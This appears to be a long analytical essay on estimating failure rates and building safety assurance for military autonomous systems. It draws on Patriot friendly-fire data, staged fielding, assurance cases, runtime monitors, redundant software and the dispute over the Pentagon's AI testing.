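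| Unit of exposure | Exposure | Failure rate | 95% upper bound | Probability level and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 18% | 47% | Frequent, high |
| Days of operation, all fire units | 1,800 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 290 | Occasional, high |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 6,500 | Remote, serious |
| Possible observations of a friendly aircraft | 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 390,000 | Improbable, medium |

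These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. The 18% depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two shoot-downs would have been 0.2% of engagements, although the software would have been no better at recognising aircraft. The rate per flight is more useful for estimating how many friendly aircraft Patriot might shoot down in the next war, provided that a similar share of flights passes near the batteries. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within range. If only 10,000 did, the rate among those was one in 5,000.

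Tests before the war would have been very unlikely to reveal the danger by repetition alone. At a rate of one shoot-down per 20,500 flights, testers would have needed about 61,000 similar flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war. A test with 3,000 flights would have had a 14% chance. Measuring the rate to within 20% would have taken about two million flights.

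Testers could have done much better by testing the weakest safeguard. Suppose that 2% of coalition aircraft did not answer the IFF challenge, and that both aircraft shot down were among them. The shootdown rate among those aircraft would be two in 820, and testers would have needed only about 1,200 flights with the IFF equipment switched off. They had reason to try it, because the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Such a test would find the fault, but testers could calculate an overall failure rate only if they also knew how often IFF failed in service.

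### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014, and the system has a more favourable record. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. Test pilots therefore had to check whether it recovered in time when they dived at the ground and whether it intervened during ordinary low flying.

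The Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s, including one whose pilot had passed out in a hard turn. These saves are strong evidence that the system is worth having, because most of those aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but they are weaker evidence of how often it works when needed. Ten successes in ten emergencies would give a 95% upper bound of 26% on its chance of failing in an emergency, and the count of saves omits any emergency that ended in a crash.

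Unwanted activations need a different measure of exposure, flight hours, because they can happen at any time in flight. If 500 fighters each fly 200 hours a year, the fleet flies 100,000 hours, and a year without an unwanted activation would put an upper bound of 3 per 100,000 hours on the rate. If pilots report only one in five unwanted activations, a year with no reports supports a bound of 15 per 100,000 hours.

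This record should be a better guide to the next year of flying than Patriot's is to the next war. Terrain changes slowly and does not involve an enemy trying to deceive the software, whereas the mixture of friendly and hostile aircraft that an air-defence system faces depends on the war.

### What service logs leave out

Armies usually notice a shoot-down, but they may not notice events that almost led to one. The software would probably have dropped the Tornado's missile label within moments, so it may have briefly given other aircraft the same label without anyone firing. If crews fired at one in five mislabelled aircraft, the two shoot-downs imply about ten mislabelled aircraft. Testers would then need about 12,000 flights, not 61,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a mislabelling. Analysts could also look for mislabellings in the batteries' recordings, if they kept any. Even for the shoot-downs,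 the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish the exact causes.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a usable log for a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a self-driving car's planned move or intervene. Ideally, the log would record the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision. Reviewers then work out what the monitor should have done. If it allowed the move, later events usually show whether that was right. If it intervened, it changed those events, and a safe stop after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as Waymo did for interventions by its safety drivers. The same difficulty arises when the software pulls an F-16 out of a dive.

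In the example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed ones. The corresponding failures for an air-defence system would be firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to fire at a missile. With two known firings at friendly aircraft, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such firings is 1.3 in 10,000 decisions. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to allow for all four being friendly fire, which raises the bound to 1.8 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad find that assuming the worst about missing detail can go wrong in conservative Bayesian calculations, where coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

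Detailed logging is possible. In a large US road trial of connected cars, recorders stored data ten times a second with matching video, and analysts later labelled the road, lighting and weather. Logging is harder for weapons. A missile destroys its recorder on impact, so it would have to transmit the data first, and an enemy may be jamming the link.

Changing a system makes its service record less relevant, as well as its test results. After 2003 the Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training for Patriot, and expected the system to adopt components from its planned successor by about 2015.

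Even an unchanged system may move to new conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much the old record still counts as evidence. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through winter and will now drive there in summer. For each season, an assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. The target is at most 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios.

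After 200 clean summer scenarios alone, the assessor can be at least 84% confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises that to about 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving helps less and less, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much confidence it can add. Military systems often move in the less favourable direction, from exercises to war. An assessor could seldom be 90% sure that war is no worse, so a long peacetime record would add even less confidence.

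### One fault across a fleet

A fleet builds up exposure quickly. But machines that run the same software can share failures, as Sparrow and colleagues warned, so their records are not always independent evidence of the failure rate.

Suppose 400 drones each fly 100 hours in a month without attacking a wrong target. If the likely cause of such an attack is a fault in one machine, such as a damaged sensor, the exposure is 40,000 hours and the upper bound is 3 in 40,000 per hour. If the likely cause is a condition that affects all the drones on the same day, such as a new kind of jamming, the exposure is 30 days and the bound is 9.5% per day. Doubling the fleet would halve the first bound and leave the second unchanged.

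Software updates are a common way for one mistake to reach every machine. If a fleet receives an update every month and one update in 200 introduces a dangerous fault, there is a 26% chance of at least one such update in five years. Even if all 60 updates in that period are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful updates is 4.9%, or about one in 20. Exposure to this kind of failure is counted in updates, so flying the drones for more hours does not lower the bound.

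Sending each update to a few drones first will catch frequent faults. If ten drones make five flights each with the new software, they have a 64% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 50 flights, but only a 1% chance if it appears once in 5,000. If the whole fleet then makes 2,000 flights a day, the rarer fault will appear about once every two or three days.

After one machine fails, its owners must decide quickly whether the others share the fault. Sparrow and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A wrong action may come from a bad sensor reading, a misidentified object, poor reasoning about the situation or a poor choice of response, and an outside observer cannot tell which. Engineers need recordings of the machine's internal steps to find the cause, and small military vehicles may lack the space, weight allowance or power for recording equipment. Without a diagnosis, a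 commander has to ground every machine or accept that another may fail the same way.

### Fielding in stages

Staged fielding limits the damage from an unknown fault. The army begins with a few machines on a restricted task and adds more if they operate safely. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how large each step can be. Its criterion is a high probability of no accident during the next stage, which takes much less evidence to establish than an extremely low failure rate over the system's whole life.

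The method builds on the argument about software that may have no dangerous faults. Let p be the assessor's probability, before service, that the system has none. Let k be the amount of future operation as a multiple of past safe operation, and x the chance that a faulty system would have come through the past operation without an accident. The probability that the next stage is also free of accidents is

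[p + (1 − p)x^(1+k)] / [p + (1 − p)x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of the system getting through the next stage safely. If p is 92% and the next stage involves five times as much operation as the past, that value is about 0.69, and the system has at least a 95% chance of getting through safely.

If the fleet stays the same size, the multiple applies equally to calendar time. A year without accidents would then support five more years. If the army adds machines at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the supported period is only √(k + 1) − 1 times the past one. The table combines figures from Bishop and colleagues:

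| Future operation, as a multiple of past | Future time, if the fleet grows steadily | Prior needed for 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 9 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A record of safe operation adds most to an assessor's confidence when the next stage is short compared with the record. An assessor who starts only 50% confident in a system can become 95% confident that it will operate safely through a stage one-fifth as long as the record so far. For a stage 100 times as long as the record, the assessor has to start almost as confident as they want to finish.

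In one example, five vehicles work in a restricted place, such as a mine, for two years without an accident. At a prior of 92%, those 120 vehicle-months support another 600. The same five vehicles could use up the 600 vehicle-months over ten years. If ten new vehicles joined every month, the 600 would last about ten months. If three joined each month for the first year and ten a month after that, it would last about 15 months. A programme manager can use this as a practical rule for setting the pace of production.

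The calculation depends heavily on the prior. If the probability of no dangerous faults is really 50%, instead of the 92% the assessor assumed, the risk of an accident in that next stage could be as high as 35%, instead of 5%.

For complex systems that are unlikely to be free of faults, Bishop and colleagues suggest using the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is very low, rather than zero. Suppose the assessor is 92% sure that a drone attacks a wrong target at most once in a million missions. Over the next 1,000 missions, a rate that low adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, which is small enough to ignore. Over 100,000 missions it could add nearly 10 percentage points, so the simple formula no longer holds and the assessor needs new evidence for a lower rate.

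A single accident still invalidates the argument, even if the system meets its requirement. If a drone's requirement allows at most one failure per 100,000 missions, and the drone fails at exactly that rate, it has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 10,000 missions. Bishop and colleagues consider a total loss of confidence reasonable early in a system's life. They say their method cannot yet handle the middle period, when a few accidents have happened but too few to measure a rate.

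These calculations also assume that the system and its use stay the same, but war changes both how often the system is used and the conditions it faces. Suppose a fleet has patrolled for a year without an accident, which at a prior of 92% would support five more years at the same rate. If war makes it fly ten times as often, it will do those five years of flying in six months. The method also has no term for an enemy who creates new conditions, so staged fielding probably works best for supply vehicles and surveillance in areas where conditions change slowly.

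Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous-vehicle safety, argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that using early accident-free testing to justify more testing puts other road users at undue risk, as does relying on an argument from "probably perfect" software. He objects to phased releases of updates for the same reason, and proposes basing expanded use on the whole safety case instead of the vehicle's record. This objection is strongest when the people at risk did not agree to the risk. Soldiers in a convoy can weigh a truck's risks against those of driving it themselves, but civilians on the road cannot. Bishop and colleagues could reply that some system has to operate first, and that their method at least limits the risk at each step. That reply succeeds only if the prior is well founded, because the early record is too short to correct a bad one.

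### The dispute over speed

People in Washington now disagree about how much evidence to require before fielding a system. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy that puts speed first in developing AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office report of 14 October 2026. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, says the strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. If so, the board could presumably waive the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09, which are department policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported.

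Fielding a weapon without further testing is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, so 12 would die during six more months of testing. The gun has a one-in-ten chance of having a fault that would kill 50 friendly people in service, and the tests have a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Testing would then save three lives on average, so fielding the gun at once is better. If the fault would affect every gun in the force and kill 500, testing would save 30 lives on average, and waiting is better. In peacetime the gun saves nobody, so a delay does much less harm. The choice therefore depends on how soon the army needs the weapon, how many machines share its software and how likely the tests are to find the fault.

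Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue against cutting testers. Both former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, they wrote after Hegseth ordered a restructuring that they say cut the office's resources by 80%. They want faster testing, with more automation and simulation, but argue that automated tools are not ready to replace experienced people and that independent tests have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that others missed. They also doubt that cutting tests saves time, because commanders hesitate to use a weapon whose limits they don't know.

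War on the Rocks reports that the office's staff was cut by roughly half, which may be a different measure from resources, and that the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The new approach is also behind schedule, as the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. That month, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department still struggled to deliver technology quickly, and suggested that requiring mature technology first could make rapid delivery possible.

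If the Pentagon tests systems less before fielding them, it will depend more on what it learns afterwards, and its arrangements for learning are weak. Three of the ten officials in the GAO's October survey did not know whether their projects would be monitored after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using them in operations. Without monitoring, nobody can measure exposure or count near misses, so nobody can estimate a failure rate or apply the method of Bishop and colleagues.

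The office that promotes these practices had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to share solutions between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the office's staffing. An earlier GAO review, described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that the military services' testing policies generally did not reflect leading practices beyond the level of department-wide policy.

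In recent operations, exposure has built up quickly. War on the Rocks reports that in the first 24 hours of the US campaign Operation Epic Fury, Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. In the most recent public test figures for Maven, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and people outside the programme cannot tell whether that gap has closed.

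A day's list of 1,000 targets provides more exposure than most test programmes obtain in a year. If reviewers checked 300 random targets from the list and found none wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong targets would be about 1%. The check would take skilled analysts' time in the middle of a war, and they would need evidence independent of the software, such as later imagery or reports from the ground.

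## Assurance cases and runtime safeguards

The US military fields weapons that must meet failure-rate limits too low to confirm with any test programme or service record. To show compliance, engineers test the parts and then calculate how often all the safeguards could fail together. Developers of autonomous systems can use the same approach, but the calculation depends on the assumption that the safeguards do not share a weakness.

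### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

A fuze sets off a munition's explosive charge, and its safety system must stop it from arming too early. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the US design standard for fuzes, allows at most one safety failure per million fuzes before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. Carl Walske, then chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set out a stricter limit for nuclear weapons in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. In normal storage and operation, the probability that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its pre-arming signal must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.

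The limit is looser for flight termination systems, which destroy a missile that strays from its planned corridor during a test. US test ranges require these systems to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence.

| System | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flight termination system | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fuze, before arming starts | 1 in 1 million fuzes | about 3 million |
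| Nuclear weapon, before pre-arming | 1 in 1 billion lifetimes | about 3 billion |

The US military standard *MIL-STD-1316E* requires fuze designers to calculate the failure rate and then verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". It forbids designs that are susceptible to common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards, and designs in which a single fault could arm the fuze before the arming cycle begins. The current edition, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), requires at least two independent safety features and a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause an accident.

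Suppose a shell's fuze has two locks. The shock of firing releases one and the shell's spin releases the other. If each lock fails in one fuze in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one fuze in a million. It takes 2,995 failure-free tests to show that a lock meets the 1-in-1,000 limit, so the two locks need about 6,000 tests, instead of the three million needed to test the whole fuze. But if an assembly error disables both locks in one fuze in 100,000, the true failure rate is about 11 in a million, and testing the locks separately would not reveal it.

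The US Department of Energy applies similar arithmetic to nuclear weapons. According to Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, two largely independent safety subsystems count as a failure rate of one in a million, and three count as one in a billion. This is consistent with each subsystem failing about once in 1,000 times. The subsystems combine strong links, which block the firing signal and are built to survive an accident, with weak links, which break early in an accident and leave the weapon unable to fire. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it destroys the strong links. Engineers can check this order by heating the parts, which is much easier than measuring a probability of one in a billion.

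Weaver notes in *One in a Million Given the Accident* that nuclear weapons have been in numerous accidents without an accidental nuclear detonation. That record is reassuring but statistically weak, because 100 accidents without a detonation would give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the chance of detonation per accident.

These arguments work best for simple physical parts. Engineers can list the ways a lock can break and test it by heating, dropping and shaking it, but they have no such list of the ways a neural network can mistake a truck for a tank.

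### One flight of an autonomous termination system

In most missile tests, a person on the ground sends the command to destroy a stray missile. An autonomous flight termination system decides on board whether to do so by comparing the missile's satellite-derived position with stored boundaries. The US Navy tested one on 13 September 2025 in a crewed NASA aircraft that deliberately flew across virtual boundaries (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026, *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*).

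The system issued the termination command after boundary crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite signal. It also switched itself off correctly when the aircraft passed a planned gate. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests using traditional methods. The flight was a sensible way to check the software's logic because the aircraft could land and fly again if the software made a mistake.

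The flight was far too short to support the 0.999 requirement. Even if the aircraft had crossed a boundary 20 times and each crossing counted as an independent trial, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%, against a limit of 0.1%. The test also did not expose the equipment to a missile's acceleration, and it stopped at the command without destroying anything.

Engineers would have to fill the gap with component tests and redundancy. Suppose a missile carries two complete termination systems, and each fails at most 3% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail at most 0.09% of the time, which meets the requirement. Showing that each system meets the 3% bound takes 122 failure-free tests, or 244 in all, with 97.5% confidence in each bound so that both hold together at 95%. But if both systems rely on satellite navigation and a stray missile loses an accurate position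 on one flight in 500, the combined failure rate is at least 0.2%, however well the systems perform otherwise.

### An assurance case for an armed vehicle

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In their method, a claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact relevant to it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a broad claim such as "the vehicle is safe" into narrower ones until tests or analysis can support each one.

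Consider an armed ground vehicle with this top claim: on no more than one mission in 10,000 will it fire a shot that lands outside its permitted area. The engineers identify three ways in which this could happen:

| Cause of a shot outside the area | Claimed limit | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle misjudges its own position | 1 in 20,000 missions | Comparison with surveying equipment over 600 hours | An enemy could transmit false satellite signals, and the tests included none |
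| The firing lock permits a shot aimed outside | 1 in 100,000 | Mathematical proof of the lock's code | The proof covers where the gun points, but a shot can ricochet |
| The crew loads the wrong boundary | 1 in 50,000 | Two people check each map | The second person may trust the first and not look closely |

The limits add up to eight in 100,000, or one in 12,500, which is within the top claim. Unlike multiplying the failure rates of two locks, adding the limits doesn't require the causes to be independent, because the chance that at least one occurs can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. The weak point is the assumption that these three causes are the only ones.

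Bloomfield and colleagues call doubts about an assurance case defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which a shot landed outside the area. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as position tests that didn't include false satellite signals.

That second doubt is serious enough to defeat the top claim. Suppose an enemy transmits false signals on one mission in 100, the vehicle fails to notice one time in ten, and one in five of those missions includes a shot that lands outside the area. Shots would then land outside the area on one mission in 5,000, twice the permitted rate. The engineers could add a second method of navigation that does not use satellites. If it caught nine out of ten of the errors the vehicle now misses, the rate would fall to one in 50,000, within the limit for position errors.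 They would need to test the vehicle with false signals to support any of these numbers.

For the map check, showing an error rate of one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 correct loadings in a row. Changing the design would be easier, for example by making the vehicle reject any boundary that does not match a copy that headquarters sends separately. Prompting such changes early may be the most practical benefit of writing an assurance case.

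### Methods for machine learning

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases and advises engineers to document doubts as well as evidence. It lists assurance cases as helping with 13 of its 15 testing challenges, including test coverage. That count is generous, because an assurance case can reveal that nobody tested a vehicle under jamming but cannot replace the missing tests. The guidebook also warns that assurance cases take a lot of time to write, can become complicated, and make it hard to calculate overall confidence.

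For systems that contain machine learning, the guidebook recommends AMLAS, a method from the University of York. It builds an assurance case for one learned component in stages that cover the component's role in the system's safety, its safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. Much of the work is turning a danger to people into a requirement that a network can be tested against.

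Suppose a vehicle travelling at 8 metres a second must detect a person while it is between 40 and 16 metres away to have room to stop. In those three seconds, a camera taking ten pictures a second takes 30. If the network missed a person in 10% of pictures and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 30 would be one in 10^30. The real chance is much higher because successive pictures are nearly identical, and a person hidden by long grass in one is probably hidden in the next. The requirement should therefore limit the rate of missed people per encounter, and the testers should count encounters rather than pictures.

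The UK Ministry of Defence has asked for safety arguments of this kind in its standards for decades. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the 1996 edition of Defence Standard 00-56 recommended supporting a claim with two different lines of argument. The 2007 edition gave guidance on high, medium and low confidence, but no numbers. The Ministry has since added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI.

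Using two lines of argument helps less if they share an assumption, such as the same operational profile. Suppose each line has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If a tenth of the errors in one line come from an assumption that the other also makes, both are wrong about 1.9% of the time.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simpler on-board safeguard that overrides the autonomous function when that function is about to do something unsafe. The autonomous termination system is a runtime monitor that responds by destroying the missile. Bloomfield and colleagues divide a monitor into three guards, covering the environment, the health of the equipment and the system's behaviour. For a drone, these might check that visibility is within limits, the camera is working, and the next move would not take the drone over a boundary.

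The monitor has to act early enough for its response to work. If a vehicle travels at 8 metres a second, takes one second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to stop. If its position estimate may be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor has to intervene 21 metres before the boundary. In a lane 100 metres wide, applying that margin on both sides leaves 58 metres for the vehicle to drive freely.

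Suppose the autonomous function attempts something unsafe in 1% of missions and the monitor misses 1% of those attempts. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe action gets through on one mission in 10,000. If a tenth of the unsafe attempts have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as dust on a sensor they share, the rate is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about one mission in 900. The table shows the same calculation for other shares, and for a monitor that is ten times better at catching ordinary unsafe attempts:

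| Share of unsafe attempts that also blind the monitor | Monitor otherwise misses 1% | Monitor otherwise misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 missions | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 990 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

If a tenth of unsafe attempts come from causes that also make the monitor fail, making the monitor ten times more reliable on the rest barely reduces the rate of unsafe actions. Giving the monitor its own sensors would help much more.

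### Does a monitor reduce the evidence needed?

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a validated runtime monitor lowers the strength of evidence required for certification, because testers then have to show that the autonomy stays within defined risk tolerances. For some failures, this can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a vehicle may leave its permitted area on at most one mission in 100,000. Without a monitor, testers would need about 300,000 failure-free missions. With an independent monitor, they would need about 3,300 trials, made up of 299 missions to show that the autonomous function tries to leave on at most one mission in 100, and 2,995 staged attempts to show that the monitor misses at most one attempt in 1,000.

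Staging the unsafe attempts reduces the amount of testing needed. Waiting for the vehicle to make them by itself would not, just as counting soldiers' interventions gave no tighter bound than counting truck miles.

Staged attempts are evidence only about the causes that testers think to stage. Suppose the vehicle and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, and on one mission in 10,000 false signals take the vehicle out of its area without the monitor detecting it. The failure rate is then at least ten times the limit, but all 3,300 trials could succeed if none included false signals.

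The guidebook's claim therefore depends on the monitor being validated. Less evidence is required for the autonomous function, but someone has to show that the monitor works, shares no important weakness with the function it watches, and responds safely. The guidebook covers part of this. It lists extra verification work as a drawback of monitors and describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. It also recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest, which would help prevent updates to the autonomous function from changing the monitor.

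The claim is most convincing for speed, height and position, which a simple program can compare with fixed limits. It is weakest for wrong-target attacks, because a monitor that recognises targets would probably have trouble with the same targets as the system it monitors.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) points out another advantage of simple monitors. If only a few million different inputs should trigger the safe response, testers can try every one. A program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs. At the speed Ashmore measured, 320 tests a second on each processor core, a 32-core computer could try them all in under four hours. There would then be no failure rate to estimate for the program's logic.

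Exhaustive testing of the monitor does not show that the requirements are right or that the sensors supply correct inputs. It also has to cover the inputs that should not trigger the monitor, because needless interventions can be dangerous too. A drone that the monitor wrongly turns back may leave soldiers without cover, and if that happens often, commanders will want to switch the monitor off.

### Redundant software

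Engineers also try to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side and the computer uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli showed how low the calculated failure rate can be. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour.

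If their failures are not independent, the same three versions together could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. The system is at least as likely to fail as any given pair of versions is to fail together. To show that the system meets a limit of one in a billion, engineers therefore have to show that each pair meets it too, which takes as much testing as the whole system would have needed.

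The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently is by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. As Butler and Finelli describe it, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and the average version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If every version had failed at that rate independently, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than that and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. One likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

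Critics disputed the credibility of these experiments, and Butler and Finelli do not settle that dispute. They explain why no experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that matter, though experiments can refute it when joint failures are common. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and pairs fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of three per 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

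The same problem is likely to affect neural networks trained on the same pictures. If two networks each misidentify 1% of trucks, and half of those errors involve camouflage that defeats both, they will agree on the wrong answer for at least one truck in 200.

Redundancy is easier to defend when the second safeguard uses a different technology. Bishop and colleagues describe the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which has a software protection system and a simpler hardware one. The software's original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Reviewers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the hardware. Extensive tests after licensing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. A military programme could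 copy this by pairing a learned system with a mechanical lock on its weapon, provided the same software does not control the lock.

### Proofs and hazard analysis

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design meets a written specification in every situation the specification covers. Its forms include model checking, in which a computer works through every state of a simplified model, and theorem proving, in which engineers build a proof step by step with the help of software. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so a proof can rule out faults that millions of tests would miss.

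The proof for the armed vehicle might show that the lock never permits firing when the calculated aim point is outside the area. It would assume that the calculated position is accurate to within 10 metres, that the model matches the code, and that the computer runs the code correctly. If false satellite signals shifted the calculated position by 200 metres, the vehicle could fire outside its area even though the proof was still valid.

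Model size also limits formal verification. A model with 20 on-off variables has about a million states, and one with 60 has more than a billion billion, although model checkers can often avoid examining each state separately. According to the guidebook, formal verification may also not suit parts of a system with complex physical interactions. It is therefore a good method for a firing lock or a boundary monitor but a poor one for a target-recognition network.

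Hazard analysis looks for dangers that the specification missed. The guidebook recommends Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each command could be unsafe. For the vehicle's command to fire, they would consider a shot when none should be fired, no shot when one is needed, a shot at the wrong time, and a burst that lasts too long.

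This method can find accidents in which every part works as designed, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after its software correctly applied criteria that were too broad. However, the analysis does not produce a failure rate, and it depends on the analysts' imagination. The hazard template by Bloomfield and colleagues includes the claim that the analysis has identified all relevant scenarios, which nobody can prove for a battlefield.

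Fault trees do produce a number, but it can mislead engineers who guess the software's failure rate. Ashmore describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if software A and mechanical part B both fail. B fails once in 100 uses and C once in 100,000. Some engineers give the software an absurdly low failure rate, such as one in 10^31. This makes C appear to cause nearly all the risk, so they spend their money on C. If the evidence supports only one failure in 100 for the software, A and B fail together once in 10,000 uses, ten times as often as C, and the money should go to A and B instead.

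### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to justify a system they already believe is safe. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the Nimrod's safety case less than two years earlier.

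Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was seriously defective. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

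Leveson's broader criticism is that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry supports that criticism, but it proposed keeping safety cases, renaming them "risk cases", and making sure they are short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft.

Another reply is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that engineers write a counter-case to try to refute the claim. For the armed vehicle, a separate team might spend a month trying to make it fire outside its area, with access to the design and permission to jam its signals. This would work better than asking the engineers who wrote the original case to list their own doubts, especially if the team does not report to the programme manager. It would still not help if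 managers ignored what the team found.

An assurance case can become wrong if nobody updates it. If engineers replace the vehicle's radio or retrain its neural network, or if the vehicle is sent to a new country, some evidence in the case no longer applies. A well-organised case at least shows which claims depended on that evidence.

### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers rarely say how likely it is that an assurance case is wrong. Bishop and colleagues point out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 sets failure rates but does not specify how confident an assessor should be that a system meets them. A British study group on nuclear safety discussed requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but no regulator had adopted the rule by 2011.

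Bishop and colleagues calculated how much the missing number matters. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the system fails with probability exactly y if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The probability that it fails on its next use is then at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

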